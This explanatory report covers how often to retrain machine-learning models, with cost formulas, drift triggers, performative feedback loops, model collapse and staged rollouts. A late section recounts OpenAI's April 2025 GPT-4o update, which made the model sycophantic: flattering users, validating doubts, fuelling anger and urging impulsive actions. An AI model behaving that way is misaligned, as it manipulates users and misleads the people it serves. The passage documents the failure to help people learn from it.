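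The tests used seven datasets: Australian electricity prices, flight delays, fake reviews on Yelp, critics' reviews of video games, wildlife photographs and two artificial sets. Each run had seven periods of past data, followed by eight periods of retraining decisions. The comparison methods were three shift detectors, each at two sensitivities, and the three versions of Mahadevan and Mathioudakis's method, described below. Regol and colleagues averaged the total cost over values of α from zero, where retraining is free, to the point where even a schedule chosen with full knowledge of the future would include no retraining.

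UPF had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets. On the seventh, flight delays, Mahadevan and Mathioudakis's method had a slightly but significantly lower cost. UPF cost 18 per cent less than the next best method on the wildlife photographs and 5 per cent less on electricity, but under half a per cent less on both sets of reviews. On the dataset where Regol and colleagues tested wrong values of α, the value had to be far off before costs rose by more than 1 per cent. However, the trial was short, at eight periods, and the method received each period's true error rates in time for the next decision. A company that waits a month for fraud reports would not have those rates in time.

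### Schedules and triggers

Most organisations use something simpler than a forecast. The table compares four policies.

| Policy | When the organisation retrains | Right answers needed before deciding | Where the cost of retraining comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | After a set time | None | In the choice of interval |
| Shift trigger | When a statistical test finds that the data have changed | None, if the test looks only at inputs | Nowhere |
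| Loss trigger | When measured errors pass a limit | A steady supply | In the limit, if someone sets it that way |
| Staleness cost | When errors on cases like the current ones have risen enough | Some recent cases | In the threshold, which past data set |

A shift trigger is a poor guide to when to retrain, because it tests whether the data have changed rather than whether the model performs worse. With enough data, the test will nearly always find a change. If the share of the agency's claims that come from one city rose from 20 to 21.5 per cent between two weeks, the change would be statistically significant, but the model might still handle those claims well. Testing many inputs also makes false alarms more likely. With 20 inputs tested weekly at the usual 5 per cent level, the agency should expect one false alarm a week even if nothing has changed.

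*McUDI* (Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues, 2024) reduces such alarms by testing only the inputs that matter most to the model. The study used models that predict failures of computing jobs and hard disks, where experts have to label the data by hand and each new version goes through a slow compliance check. Its retraining trigger kept performance close to that of periodic retraining while requiring about 30,000 fewer labels for the jobs and 260,000 fewer for the disks.

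Even an accurate drift detector doesn't take the cost of retraining into account. In Regol and colleagues' electricity test, the detector ADWIN, at its stricter setting, triggered one retraining on average whether the cost parameter α was 0.9 or 0.1. The best schedule had no retrainings at the higher cost and between five and six at the lower, so ADWIN triggered too many in the first case and far too few in the second. A team can change the detector's sensitivity, but nobody has a rule for converting the dollar cost of retraining into a significance level.

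Mahadevan and Mathioudakis bring in both the cost and the cases that the model actually has to judge. Their example is an estate agency whose customers ask only about mansions. If the prices of studio flats change, the model's errors on new sales data go up, but its customers won't notice. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis therefore weight each error by how closely that sale resembles the current queries. For a query *q*, recent labelled data *D* and a model *M*, the staleness cost is

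ψ(*q*, *D*, *M*) = (1/|*D*|) Σ sim(*q*, *x*) × loss(*M*, *x*, *y*)

where sim is close to 1 for very similar cases and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They add this up over all current queries and subtract the same sum computed on the data the model was trained on. The subtraction removes errors that were there from the start, which retraining would not cure. One version of their method retrains when the result passes a threshold, another when its running total does, and a third at a fixed interval. In each case a search over past data finds the setting with the lowest combined cost.

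On the electricity data, the threshold version cost 8 per cent more than the best possible schedule, averaged over a range of retraining costs, while ADWIN cost 286 per cent more. The threshold version retrained 2.4 times on average and ADWIN 20 times. This comparison favours the threshold version because it uses the same staleness cost that the method tries to minimise. ADWIN was more accurate, at 72 per cent against 68, and it was also more accurate on the other two real datasets. ADWIN's extra retrainings therefore gave it some extra accuracy, and whether they were wasteful depends on the price of retraining.

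### Can a trigger beat the calendar?

Two simulations from 2026 had opposite results. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared a fixed schedule, a loss trigger and ADWIN on artificial data, network-intrusion records and American consumer loans, with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 retrainings per run. The schedule worked best for models that are not updated between retrainings. After a sudden change in the artificial data, it averaged 70 per cent accuracy, against 62 for the loss trigger and 61 for ADWIN. After a gradual change, the figures were 71, 61 and 55. The triggers did slightly better only when the data kept switching back and forth, and that difference could be due to chance.

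The loss trigger failed mainly because it carried out between 66 and 77 per cent of its retrainings before the change had happened. Its settings largely explain this. The trigger fired when the error rate over the last 200 predictions passed 27 per cent, and the normal rate was about 24 per cent. Chance alone typically moves the rate by 3 points in a sample of 200, so false alarms were bound to be frequent. ADWIN often missed slow changes. It also used up its whole budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial settings on a set of card payments that Dasari tried and rejected, because fraud was so rare that the error rate fluctuated on its own.

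Katz (2026), in *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt*, found that retraining on a trigger beat retraining on a fixed schedule in all 72 of the changing scenarios he simulated, with total costs about a third lower on average. He tuned both policies on separate practice runs. More importantly, his trigger compared the deployed model with a shadow model, a copy that keeps learning from new data but makes no decisions. He retrained when the two had drifted unusually far apart for a model of that age. A standard statistical alarm did almost as well when Katz applied it to the gap between the two models' scores.

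The performance gap between a deployed model and its shadow estimates what retraining would gain. The deployed model's error rate alone can't estimate this gain, because it also rises when cases get harder. This difference between the two measures probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies, although Katz's simulation used a very simple model for which he could compute the gap exactly. When he set the cost of retraining very low, the trigger's lead shrank and it won only 48 of the 72 scenarios.

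A shadow model has to be trained too, so it saves little if computing is the main expense. It makes more sense where most of the cost is in reviewing and approving a new version, as it would be at the benefits agency. An organisation is better off with a schedule if it has no shadow model, its error rates are noisy or its labels arrive slowly. It should check that a version can be trained and deployed within one interval. In one of Dasari's settings, retraining was scheduled every 500 steps but training and deployment took 520, so every second retraining was skipped.

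Retraining may not be worth its cost if a model can learn from each case as the right answer comes in. When Dasari let the models do this, none of the retraining policies beat never retraining by a meaningful margin. But the models were simple linear ones and the right answers arrived immediately, so the result doesn't carry over to fraud or credit, where answers can take weeks or months.

### Daily updates in advertising, rare ones in forecasting

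Advertising systems come closest to those conditions, because a click is a label that arrives within minutes. In *X-split Argus*, Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly a click-prediction model gets worse without retraining, in an advertising system that handles roughly a hundred thousand requests a second. The new model's error measure was 0.81 per cent lower than that of the system it replaced. When they froze the new model and tested it on later days, its lead over the production system fell by about 0.05 percentage points a day. They compared the two on the same day's traffic, so a day when clicks were harder to predict would not be mistaken for decay. If the decline continued at that rate, the lead would disappear in about 16 days, though the test covered gaps of only four days.

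Ploshkin and colleagues now update the model every day on the latest three days of clicks. The extra computing costs little compared with serving the ads, so *c* is low and the formula gives a short interval. Data preparation, training and deployment still leave the model one to two days behind, and their results suggest that removing this delay would bring a further gain.

Parts of one system can need updating at different intervals. In *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking*, Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) describe a model at the Russian company Yandex that condenses each user's history into a stored summary. Using a six-month-old model removed 3.40 points of the improvement that the model brings to search ads, while using five-day-old summaries removed 0.38. They conclude that retraining the model matters much more than refreshing the summaries. But the average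 loss per day of delay was about 0.02 points for the model and 0.08 for the summaries, so the summaries went stale faster. The cost of refreshing summaries for hundreds of millions of users is a better reason to do it sparingly. Yandex updates a user's summary when that user clicks an ad, and updates the other summaries once a week.

Some recommendation systems combine several kinds of update. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) describes small local adjustments within each hour, a full copy of newly trained parameters every hour, and complete retraining after days or weeks if, for example, the design changes. These updates differ in cost and in how much staleness they remove, so each needs its own interval.

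Sales and demand forecasting is at the other extreme. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) found that models trained on many series at once, such as the sales of thousands of products, stayed accurate without continuous retraining. For some series, the best choice was not to retrain. Forecasts that include a range of uncertainty needed somewhat more frequent updates than single-number forecasts, which fits the earlier finding that a model's probabilities tend to become inaccurate before its rankings do.

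If a model's probabilities are the only thing that has drifted, recalibration may be a cheaper fix than retraining. It adjusts the model's outputs without changing the model, for instance by scaling every estimate down when fraud becomes rarer. *Some models are useful, but for how long?* (2024) treats the choice between recalibrating and refitting as an investment decision: recalibration is quick and fairly cheap but may rely on a model that no longer fits the circumstances, while refitting removes that risk but can cost tens of thousands of dollars. Recalibration would be the first thing to try for the Australian hospital whose model still ranked patients well but got the number of beds wrong.

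### Language models: documents, examples or a new model

Retraining a large language model from scratch costs so much that the formula nearly always gives a long interval. If retraining cost $5 million and the daily cost of staleness still rose by $400 each day, the best interval would be 158 days, and retraining and staleness together would cost about $63,000 a day. Adding more text of the same kind wouldn't improve the model much. Regol and colleagues cite an early scaling law under which a model's loss is proportional to the amount of training data raised to the power −0.095, so 10 per cent more data lowers the loss by less than 1 per cent. The case for full retraining therefore depends on what is new in the data, which an organisation can often supply more cheaply in other ways.

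Looking up current documents works best for facts that are written down. When benefit rates change in April, the agency can replace one page in its document store, and the next letter the model drafts can use the new figure. If the old rate had been trained into the model's parameters, it would be hard to find and remove. The agency still has to check that the search finds the new page and that the old one is gone, since the agents in AgingBench often answered with an outdated value even though the current one was in storage.

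Fine-tuning adjusts an existing model with a much smaller set of new examples. It suits changes in how the model should judge or respond, as with the previous section's classifier of politicians' tweets, which needed newly labelled tweets. If caseworkers can state the new pattern in a sentence, such as "people who work through shift apps often have many employers", the agency can first try adding it to the model's instructions, which costs almost nothing. Fine-tuning is for patterns that staff can recognise in individual cases but can't write down as a rule, and it needs correct labels, as a fraud model does.

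Full retraining, or a switch to a newer model, is still the answer when the model can't do the work even with the right documents and good examples in its prompt. The agency can test for this before spending anything on training by rerunning a sample of recent failures with the relevant documents in the prompt, much as AgingBench did. Better documents or search can fix the failures that disappear, while those that remain are candidates for fine-tuning or a stronger model.

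## When does frequent retraining do harm?

The cost formulas in the previous section assume that newer data give a better model. This may not hold if the deployed model has already changed what happens to the people in the data.

Suppose a hospital's model estimates each patient's risk of kidney failure and warns staff when the risk is 20 per cent or more. Among patients with a certain pattern of blood results, 40 in 100 would suffer kidney failure under ordinary care. Staff act on the model's warnings, and only 10 in 100 of these patients suffer kidney failure. If the hospital then retrains the model on records from this period alone, the next version will estimate their risk at 10 per cent and give no warning. Staff will go back to ordinary care, and 40 in 100 will suffer kidney failure again. A third version, trained on the records from that second period, would start warning again.

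Each version describes its training data correctly, but the records leave out why the patients were safe, so a correct warning looks wrong. The feedback loop at the benefits agency had the opposite effect, because a caseworker's trust in a wrong flag made the flag look right.

A hospital gets its first silent version after one month if it retrains monthly and after twelve if it retrains yearly. Monthly retraining also replaces the silent version sooner, so in the long run about half of these patients go without a warning on either schedule. Keeping older records in the training data only delays the failure. If every period counts equally, the estimated risk is 25 per cent after one period of warnings, 20 per cent after two and 17.5 per cent after three, after which the warnings stop.

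### One retraining in simulated intensive care

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated this loop in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, using records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often clinicians followed a model's warnings and how often the resulting treatment worked.

In the first scenario, a hospital used a model that predicts death and then retrained it once. Vaid and colleagues set the warning threshold so that the model always caught 90 per cent of the patients who died, and measured its specificity, the share of survivors who got no false alarm. The retrained model lost between 9 and 39 per cent of its specificity. If the original model's specificity were 80 per cent, it would raise 200 false alarms for every 1,000 survivors, and the retrained model would raise between about 270 and 510. False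 alarms increased because a model trained on data in which many very sick patients survived has to warn about many more people to catch the same share of deaths.

A model can also spoil the data for a different model. In the second scenario, the hospital first used a model that predicted acute kidney injury and then built a new one to predict death, whose specificity was 8 to 15 per cent lower as a result. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains this using sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Preventing sepsis also prevents some deaths, so a sepsis warning changes the data on deaths too. In the third scenario, two models ran side by side and each cut the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 per cent, because once staff had acted on one prediction, the patient data behind the other were out of date.

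These losses depend on the rates assumed for how often clinicians follow the model and how well the treatment works, and hospitals rarely know either in advance. The simulation therefore shows that a single retraining can do serious damage, but not how often this happens in practice.

Frequent retraining did help in another hospital simulation. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* replayed five years of children's emergency visits. The AUROC of a model that was never retrained fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, while weekly retraining kept it at 0.838. Fortnightly and monthly retraining did about as well. Nobody had acted on these predictions, because the simulation used old records, and predicting that a child will need a bed doesn't change how ill the child is. The risk of harm from retraining is greatest when staff use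 a prediction to prevent the outcome it predicts.

### Keeping some patients outside the loop

One remedy is a hold-out set, a random group of patients for whom the hospital calculates no risk score. The model doesn't influence their care, so the hospital trains the next version on their data alone. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) proposed this and noted its main drawback, which is that these patients lose any benefit of the warnings.

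In the kidney example, suppose the hospital holds out 50 of every 1,000 patients with the risky blood pattern. About 20 of the 50 suffer kidney failure instead of 5, which is 15 extra cases. A silent version would lead to 300 extra cases among the full 1,000. The 50 patients also provide a usable estimate of 40 per cent, plus or minus about 14 points, which is still above the warning threshold. With only 10 patients, the margin would be about 30 points either way. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) analyses how to choose the size of the hold-out set, and argues that not using one is often the less ethical option. A hold-out set limits the harm from poor predictions to the people in it, while the alternatives give everyone inaccurate scores.

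The hospital can't save those 15 patients by training on people who got a score but no treatment. Staff may have left them untreated because of reassuring signs that aren't in the records, so training on them would make the pattern look safer than it is. The hospital has to choose the hold-out group at random and set it aside beforehand. A random group also works as a continuing trial. As *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) explains, the difference in outcomes between the two groups measures how much good the model does.

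Vaid and colleagues recommend at least recording which patients a model has influenced. This doesn't require withholding warnings from any patient, but the record alone doesn't repair the training data. The hospital would still have to estimate what would have happened to those patients without the model, which requires knowing how well the treatment works. Where a treatment is effective and the outcome is death, I expect few hospitals would accept a hold-out set, so they may have to rely on these estimates.

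### When repeated retraining settles down

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of such loops. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default.

In an invented example, a group of borrowers has a 10 per cent risk of default at the normal interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point of real risk through higher interest. The first model predicts 10 per cent, and 15 per cent default. The retrained model predicts 15 per cent, and 17.5 per cent default. Later versions approach 20 per cent, where the prediction and the outcome agree. Perdomo and colleagues call a model at that point performatively stable, meaning that retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model.

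They prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. γ measures how sharply the model's loss rises on either side of its best parameters, and β measures how strongly a change in the data affects the slope of the loss. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For the bank, γ and β are equal and ε is 0.5, so the distance halves every time. If each point of predicted risk added 1.2 points of real risk, the predictions would rise from 10 to 22 to 36 per cent and keep rising.

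The hospital's model breaks the condition in a different way. A tiny drop in the estimate, from just above 20 per cent to just below, changes the care of every patient with that blood pattern, so no finite ε describes the response. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example, in which retraining alternates between two answers forever and no stable model exists. If staff increased their care gradually as the estimate rose, the hospital's estimates could settle.

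A stable model isn't necessarily a good one. At 20 per cent the bank's predictions are exactly right, so neither an accuracy check nor another retraining would reveal a problem, yet half of the risk comes from the bank's own interest rates. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable models are close to the best possible one when feedback is weak, but this isn't guaranteed when feedback is stronger. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example where the only stable model is the worst of all possible models, and retraining reliably leads to it when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β.

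The basic theory also assumes that people have fully responded to one version of a model before the next retraining. In practice, some applicants learn what a new model rewards much sooner than others. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) extends the theory to gradual responses and gives conditions under which retraining still settles near an optimal model.

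### An AI that learns from its own users

People also pick up beliefs from AI systems and write them down, and later systems train on that text. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) model this loop in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* and ask how the speed of updating affects what people end up believing.

Each person starts with one noisy but unbiased piece of evidence about some fixed quantity. No further evidence ever arrives. In every round, people move their beliefs towards those of the people they listen to and towards the AI's output, while the AI learns from everybody's current beliefs. With the symbols slightly changed, the equations are

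*m*(*t*) = Σ *wᵢ* *pᵢ*(*t*)

*a*(*t*+1) = ρ *a*(*t*) + (1 − ρ) *m*(*t*)

*pᵢ*(*t*+1) = (1 − *bᵢ*) Σ *Tᵢⱼ* *pⱼ*(*t*) + *bᵢ* *a*(*t*)

where *pᵢ* is person *i*'s belief, *a* is the AI's output and *m* is the average belief in its training data. The training weight *wᵢ* is person *i*'s share of those data, *Tᵢⱼ* is how much person *i* listens to person *j*, and *bᵢ* is how much person *i* relies on the AI. The parameter ρ is the share of its old output that the AI keeps in each round, so a lower ρ means faster updating. It isn't the same thing as a retraining interval. A company can retrain often and still have a high ρ if each version mixes a little new data into a lot of old.

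Everyone eventually reaches the same belief, a weighted average of the original evidence. The best average would weight each person's evidence equally. Acemoglu and colleagues measure the gap between the shared belief and this best average, with and without the AI.

The main result is for a population divided into a majority and a minority. Homophily, *h*, is how many times more likely a link is within a group than between groups. If the majority is twice the size of the minority and homophily is 5, a majority member gives 10/11 of their attention to their own group, and a minority member gives 5/7. Because the minority listens to the majority much more than the majority listens to the minority, the majority's evidence has a weight of 22/29, or 0.759, when there is no AI, compared with an ideal of 0.667.

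Now add an AI on which everyone relies with *b* = 0.2. Write *w* for the majority's total share of the training data. Theorem 1 of the paper gives the final belief for any network, and in this case it reduces to

weight on the majority's evidence = [*w* + (1 − ρ)(2.850 + 1.244*w*)] / [1 + 5(1 − ρ)]

| Majority's share of the training data | Fastest updating (ρ close to 0) | Slow updating (ρ = 0.9) |
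|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.724 | 0.690 |
| 1/2 | 0.662 | 0.565 |

Slower updating brings the result closer to the ideal when the share is 2/3, but moves it further away when the share is 1/2. In the second case, the result is almost exactly ideal with the fast AI but off by 0.102 with the slow one, which is a larger error than the 0.092 without any AI.

In the formula, the result approaches *w* as ρ approaches 1. A very slow AI keeps its first output, which it formed from people's original evidence before they had talked to each other, and everyone gradually adopts it. That works well only if the training data have the right balance. A fast AI keeps absorbing conversations in which the majority is already too influential. In the second row, this bias happens to cancel out a training share that was too low.

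### One set of weights for many communities

A developer that knew the community could exploit such a cancellation. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that in any known two-group community, some range of training weights improves on having no AI, however fast the updating. Their Theorem 2 concerns a developer that must choose one *w* without knowing how divided people are or who relies on the AI. It considers every possible level of reliance in each group and a range of homophily. For a majority twice the minority's size, that range starts somewhere above 4 and extends past 40. Some range of training weights improves learning in all of these communities when ρ is above a threshold, but none does when ρ is below it. The proof puts the threshold at 1/2 or higher.

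Two communities with a homophily of 40 show the conflict. In the first, the majority relies heavily on the AI (*b* = 0.8) and the minority hardly does (0.1). In the second, these figures are reversed. Theorem 1 gives the majority shares for which the AI does better than no AI:

| Who relies heavily on the AI | Fastest updating | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| The majority | 0.79 to 0.93 | 0.63 to 0.85 |
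| The minority | 0.20 to 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.70 |

With the fastest updating, the two ranges don't overlap, so any choice that helps one community harms the other. At ρ = 0.9, every share from 0.63 to 0.70 helps both. Slow updating makes the result depend less on who talks to whom, which the developer doesn't know, and more on the training weights, which the developer controls.

The theorem is therefore about robustness, and does not show that slower updating always improves knowledge. It also covers a very wide range of communities. A developer with even rough survey data on who uses its system could rule out many of them, and might then find weights that work with faster updating. The paper does not test any of this on real systems or real people.

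Its other remedy is to use a separate system for each topic, trained only on the group with first-hand evidence about that topic. This improves learning on every topic, however fast the systems are updated, assuming each group relies more on the system for its own topic than the other group does. A single system with one set of weights for all topics does worse than the separate systems on at least one topic.

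### A changing world

An earlier simulation found that updating an AI too rarely does harm. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) modelled 1,000 people in a world where the best behaviour sometimes changes. People can work out the best behaviour for themselves, which carries a penalty and succeeds about two times in three, or copy an AI without a penalty. At each update, the AI takes on the population's average level of knowledge.

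When the AI updated too rarely, people ended up with a poorer understanding of the world, and the damage was greater the faster the world changed. Beyond a certain frequency, which also depended on the rate of change, more updates made almost no difference. For example, if the best behaviour in the simulation has a 1 per cent chance of changing at each step, an answer that is ten steps old has about a 10 per cent chance of being out of date, so updating at every step instead of every tenth can remove only a small amount of staleness. If the chance of change is 50 per cent, an answer that old is almost certainly out of date.

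The two studies' conclusions differ mostly because they make different assumptions about new information. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the truth is fixed and all the evidence arrives at the start, so an update can only add opinions that people and the AI have already mixed together. In the model of Collins and colleagues, the truth changes and people keep investigating it, so an update adds discoveries that the AI didn't have. This second model also leaves out the divided groups that cause the distortion in the first. An AI that answers questions about a long-settled historical event is closer to the first case, and one that answers questions about this month's benefit rules is closer to the second.

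Most deployed models face both kinds of change at once. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine them by writing the data at time *t* as

*D*ₜ(θ) = (1 − λₜ) *D*(θ) + λₜ *P*ₜ

where *D*(θ) is the part of the data that responds to the model θ, *P*ₜ is the part that changes for outside reasons, and λₜ is the outside part's share. If λ is the lowest value that this share takes, the condition for keeping the feedback under control becomes

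ε < γ/[(1 − λ)β]

Outside data make the condition easier to meet. The bank whose predictions diverged at ε = 1.2 would meet it if at least 30 per cent of its data came from borrowers the model did not affect, because the limit would rise from 1 to about 1.43. But retraining then has to follow a moving target, and the guarantee weakens as the target's total movement grows. In experiments with credit records, a larger outside share helped when the outside data stayed the same and hurt when they jumped at random. Lee and Zrnic conclude that retraining on the newest data works when shifts are mild and fails when they are unpredictable.

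An organisation choosing a retraining interval therefore needs to know both how fast the world is changing and how much of its new data the model has influenced. If nearly all of the benefits agency's new records come from claims that the model flagged, the agency would gain more from extra random checks than from retraining more often.

### Training on text written by models

For language models, the extreme form of this loop is model collapse, in which models get worse over generations because they train on the output of earlier ones. Rare material disappears first. Suppose a fact appears in 1 of every 1,000 documents and each generation trains on 1,000 documents written by the previous one. Each training set then has about a 37 per cent chance of missing the fact, and once it is missing, later generations cannot learn it.

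The result depends on whether the developer keeps the original data. Acemoglu and colleagues cite the work by Shumailov and colleagues that named the problem, and a 2024 paper by Gerstgrasser and colleagues on avoiding it by accumulating real and generated data together. In the example, a developer that keeps the original human documents in every training set can't lose the fact altogether, though it may make up a smaller share of the data. Frequent retraining is most dangerous if each round replaces the old data with newly collected text, because every round can then lose more information.

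Generated data can also add knowledge if something outside the model checks them. For instance, a compiler can show whether code runs. Collins and colleagues simulated an AI that sometimes learned directly from the world instead of from people. The population's understanding improved substantially when the AI usually learned correctly and with little effort. Understanding got worse when the AI often drew wrong conclusions, unless people checked its answers before accepting them.

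## What does a gradual rollout catch, and what does the wait cost?

A new version can be worse than the one it replaces, as the hospital's silent version was. To find this out while few people depend on the new version, organisations usually test it in steps, each closer to real use than the last.

Engineers first test the new version offline on past cases with known answers. These tests harm nobody and can cover thousands of cases quickly, but they reveal only the faults that engineers thought to measure, and the test cases are older than the ones the version will handle. At the benefits agency, a test set from before the shift-work apps would contain very few honest claimants with nine employers.

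The agency can then run the new version alongside the old one, scoring every live claim with both but showing caseworkers only the old version's scores. This exposes missing inputs and odd results on current claims, and it takes little staff time. If the two versions disagree on 300 of 10,000 claims, caseworkers can find out which is more accurate by checking just those 300. But the agency can't learn how people will react to scores they don't see. Staff might trust the new flags too much, for example. The limitation is greater for a chatbot, because a user's second message depends on the first answer, and the user never sees the new version's answer.

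After that, the new version decides a small share of real cases. *Towards enterprise-ready AI deployments* (Muthusamy, Slominski and Ishakian, 2019) suggests refining this step by using the new model only where its confidence is high, or only on inputs that resemble past ones, and sending everything else to the old model or a caseworker. The organisation would then lower the confidence threshold as results came in. This reduces the early risk, but it makes the early results look too good, because the new model gets the hardest cases last. The agency should probably slow down as it lowers the threshold.

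If a problem appears at any point, the agency can roll back to the old version, but this doesn't restart the payments that the new version stopped. The old model also can't recover facts that the new one cut from an agent's condensed notes, unless there is a backup of the notes.

### How many cases it takes to see a fault

Suppose a fault affects 1 in 10,000 cases. The chance that *N* cases include no faulty ones is (1 − 1/10,000)^*N*, which drops to 5 per cent when *N* is about 30,000. A company whose new version handles 10,000 cases a day therefore needs three days for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once. The benefits agency's new version handles 2,500, 5,000 and 7,500 claims in the three weeks of its rollout, or 15,000 in total, which gives a 78 per cent chance. That leaves a 22 per cent chance that the agency would move to full use without having seen the fault.

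This assumes that staff recognise the fault when they see it. They will if the software crashes, but a wrong fraud flag looks the same as a correct one. If they recognise one faulty case in ten, the company needs 300,000 cases, which takes a month.

A small rise in a common error is harder still to detect. The agency would need about 3,800 claims for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in its error rate from 2 to 3 per cent at the usual significance level. For a rise from 2 to 2.2 per cent, it would need about 80,000 for each version, or 16 weeks of claims split evenly between the two. It would also need to know the right answer for each claim.

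When warnings take time to arrive, sending only a small share of cases to the new model limits how many people a fault harms before the first complaint. Each stage should therefore last at least as long as the slowest important warning takes to arrive. An organisation that learns every result within seconds can go through the stages in hours. However, a small share doesn't always reduce the number of people a fault reaches before someone notices. If a fault affects one case in 10,000, then 30,000 cases will include an average of three faulty ones, whether the model handles them in three days or thirty.

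### Faults that a rollout misses

Some harm appears only after the rollout has finished. Cardholders at the payments company take up to 30 days to report fraud, so a five-day trial would end before most of the evidence came in. A lender may wait many months to see which borrowers default. The kidney-failure model would have passed almost any rollout, because its warnings did prevent kidney failure and the damage came later, from the next retraining.

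Other harm goes unnoticed because nobody measures it. Entrepreneur's *AI Is Accelerating Software Development* gives the example of a test suite that runs every branch of a shop's checkout code but never checks that a customer paying in a second currency is charged the right amount. Running those tests more often wouldn't reveal a wrong charge.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

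The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of each user, and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

The offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. No test before release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the good results over these impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

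The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid new faults.

The trial measured ratings, preferences and usage, and a flattering model can do well on all of these. It did not lack users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a trial with even 1 per cent of them would have included five million people. Adding more users to the trial would probably have strengthened the case for release. A slower rollout might have left time for complaints from outside the company to arrive while fewer people were affected.

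OpenAI responded mainly by changing its pre-release checks. It said that behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release even if the evidence was only qualitative and the user trials looked good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy, planned trials with volunteers for some updates, and promised to announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. The number of good updates delayed by the new blocking rule depends on how often testers have doubts about harmless changes, and OpenAI gives no figure for that.

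### Putting a price on the review

The earlier cost formula can include both faulty updates and the review delay. Let *p* be the chance that a new version has a serious fault, *H* the cost of the harm if that fault gets into use, *q* the share of such faults that the review catches, and *d* the review delay in days. Then

daily cost = (*c* + *p*(1 − *q*)*H*)/*n* + *s*(*d* + *n*/2)

Each retraining now costs *c* plus the expected harm from faults that the review misses. The review delay adds *d* days to each version's average age, as late labels did. The best interval is

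*n* = √(2[*c* + *p*(1 − *q*)*H*]/*s*)

For the payments company, *c* is $20,000 and *s* is $400. Suppose 2 per cent of its updates are faulty and each faulty update causes $3 million of harm. The table compares three hypothetical reviews, each with its best retraining interval.

| Review delay | Faults caught | Best interval | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 20 days | $8,000 |
| 5 days | 75% | 13 days | $7,300 |
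| 10 days | 90% | 11 days | $8,600 |

The first five days of review add $2,000 a day in staleness costs but save about $2,700 a day elsewhere. The next five add another $2,000 a day and save only about $700, because they catch 15 per cent more of the faults. A review that caught every fault would be worth $4,000 a day to this company, the same amount that a ten-day delay costs in staleness. Better checking also makes it worthwhile to retrain more often, since each update carries less risk.

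These figures are only an illustration. Organisations rarely know *p* or *q* well, and the ranking changes with the assumptions. If a faulty update did less than about $2 million of harm, the company would do best with no review. If the harm were above about $11.5 million, the ten-day review would cost less than the five-day one. The two reviews would cost nearly the same if the model aged at a tenth of the speed.

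The formula also leaves out the time the company spends repairing a version after catching a fault, during which the old model gets staler. It assumes that *p* stays the same however long the interval, although a version that follows a long gap may bring more changes at once.

A staged rollout lowers *H*, the harm from a fault, but it adds staleness because some cases still go to the old version. If the new version's share rises evenly over six days, the old version handles half the cases on average, which adds as much staleness as a three-day delay and costs the company $1,200 a day. With the five-day review in place, the rollout wouldn't pay for itself even if it halved *H*. If *H* were $30 million instead of $3 million, the rollout would save about $1,700 a day.

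### Time spent testing and time spent waiting

A long delay doesn't necessarily mean thorough checks. *Towards Self-Regulating AI* (Kurshan, Shen and Chen, 2020) described how banks reviewed AI models. Under most banks' guidelines, the review was supposed to take weeks or months, but the whole process often took close to a year or longer. Banks locked the model during the review, so it aged, while fraud tactics in person-to-person payments could change within days.

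Much of the time went to backlogs and committees, some of which had subcommittees with their own reviews. If a committee recommended a significant change, the developers made it and the process started again with a new locked version. At the rate the payments company's model went stale, a year's delay would cost $146,000 a day, far more than any review could save. A bank could remove much of that delay and still catch as many faults, for example by running reviews in parallel or giving feedback during development.

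Kurshan and colleagues argue for more automation and describe reviews in general terms without counting them, so their account doesn't establish how long a typical bank's review took. It is also six years old. The argument applies best to fraud models, because models that age more slowly lose much less during a long review.

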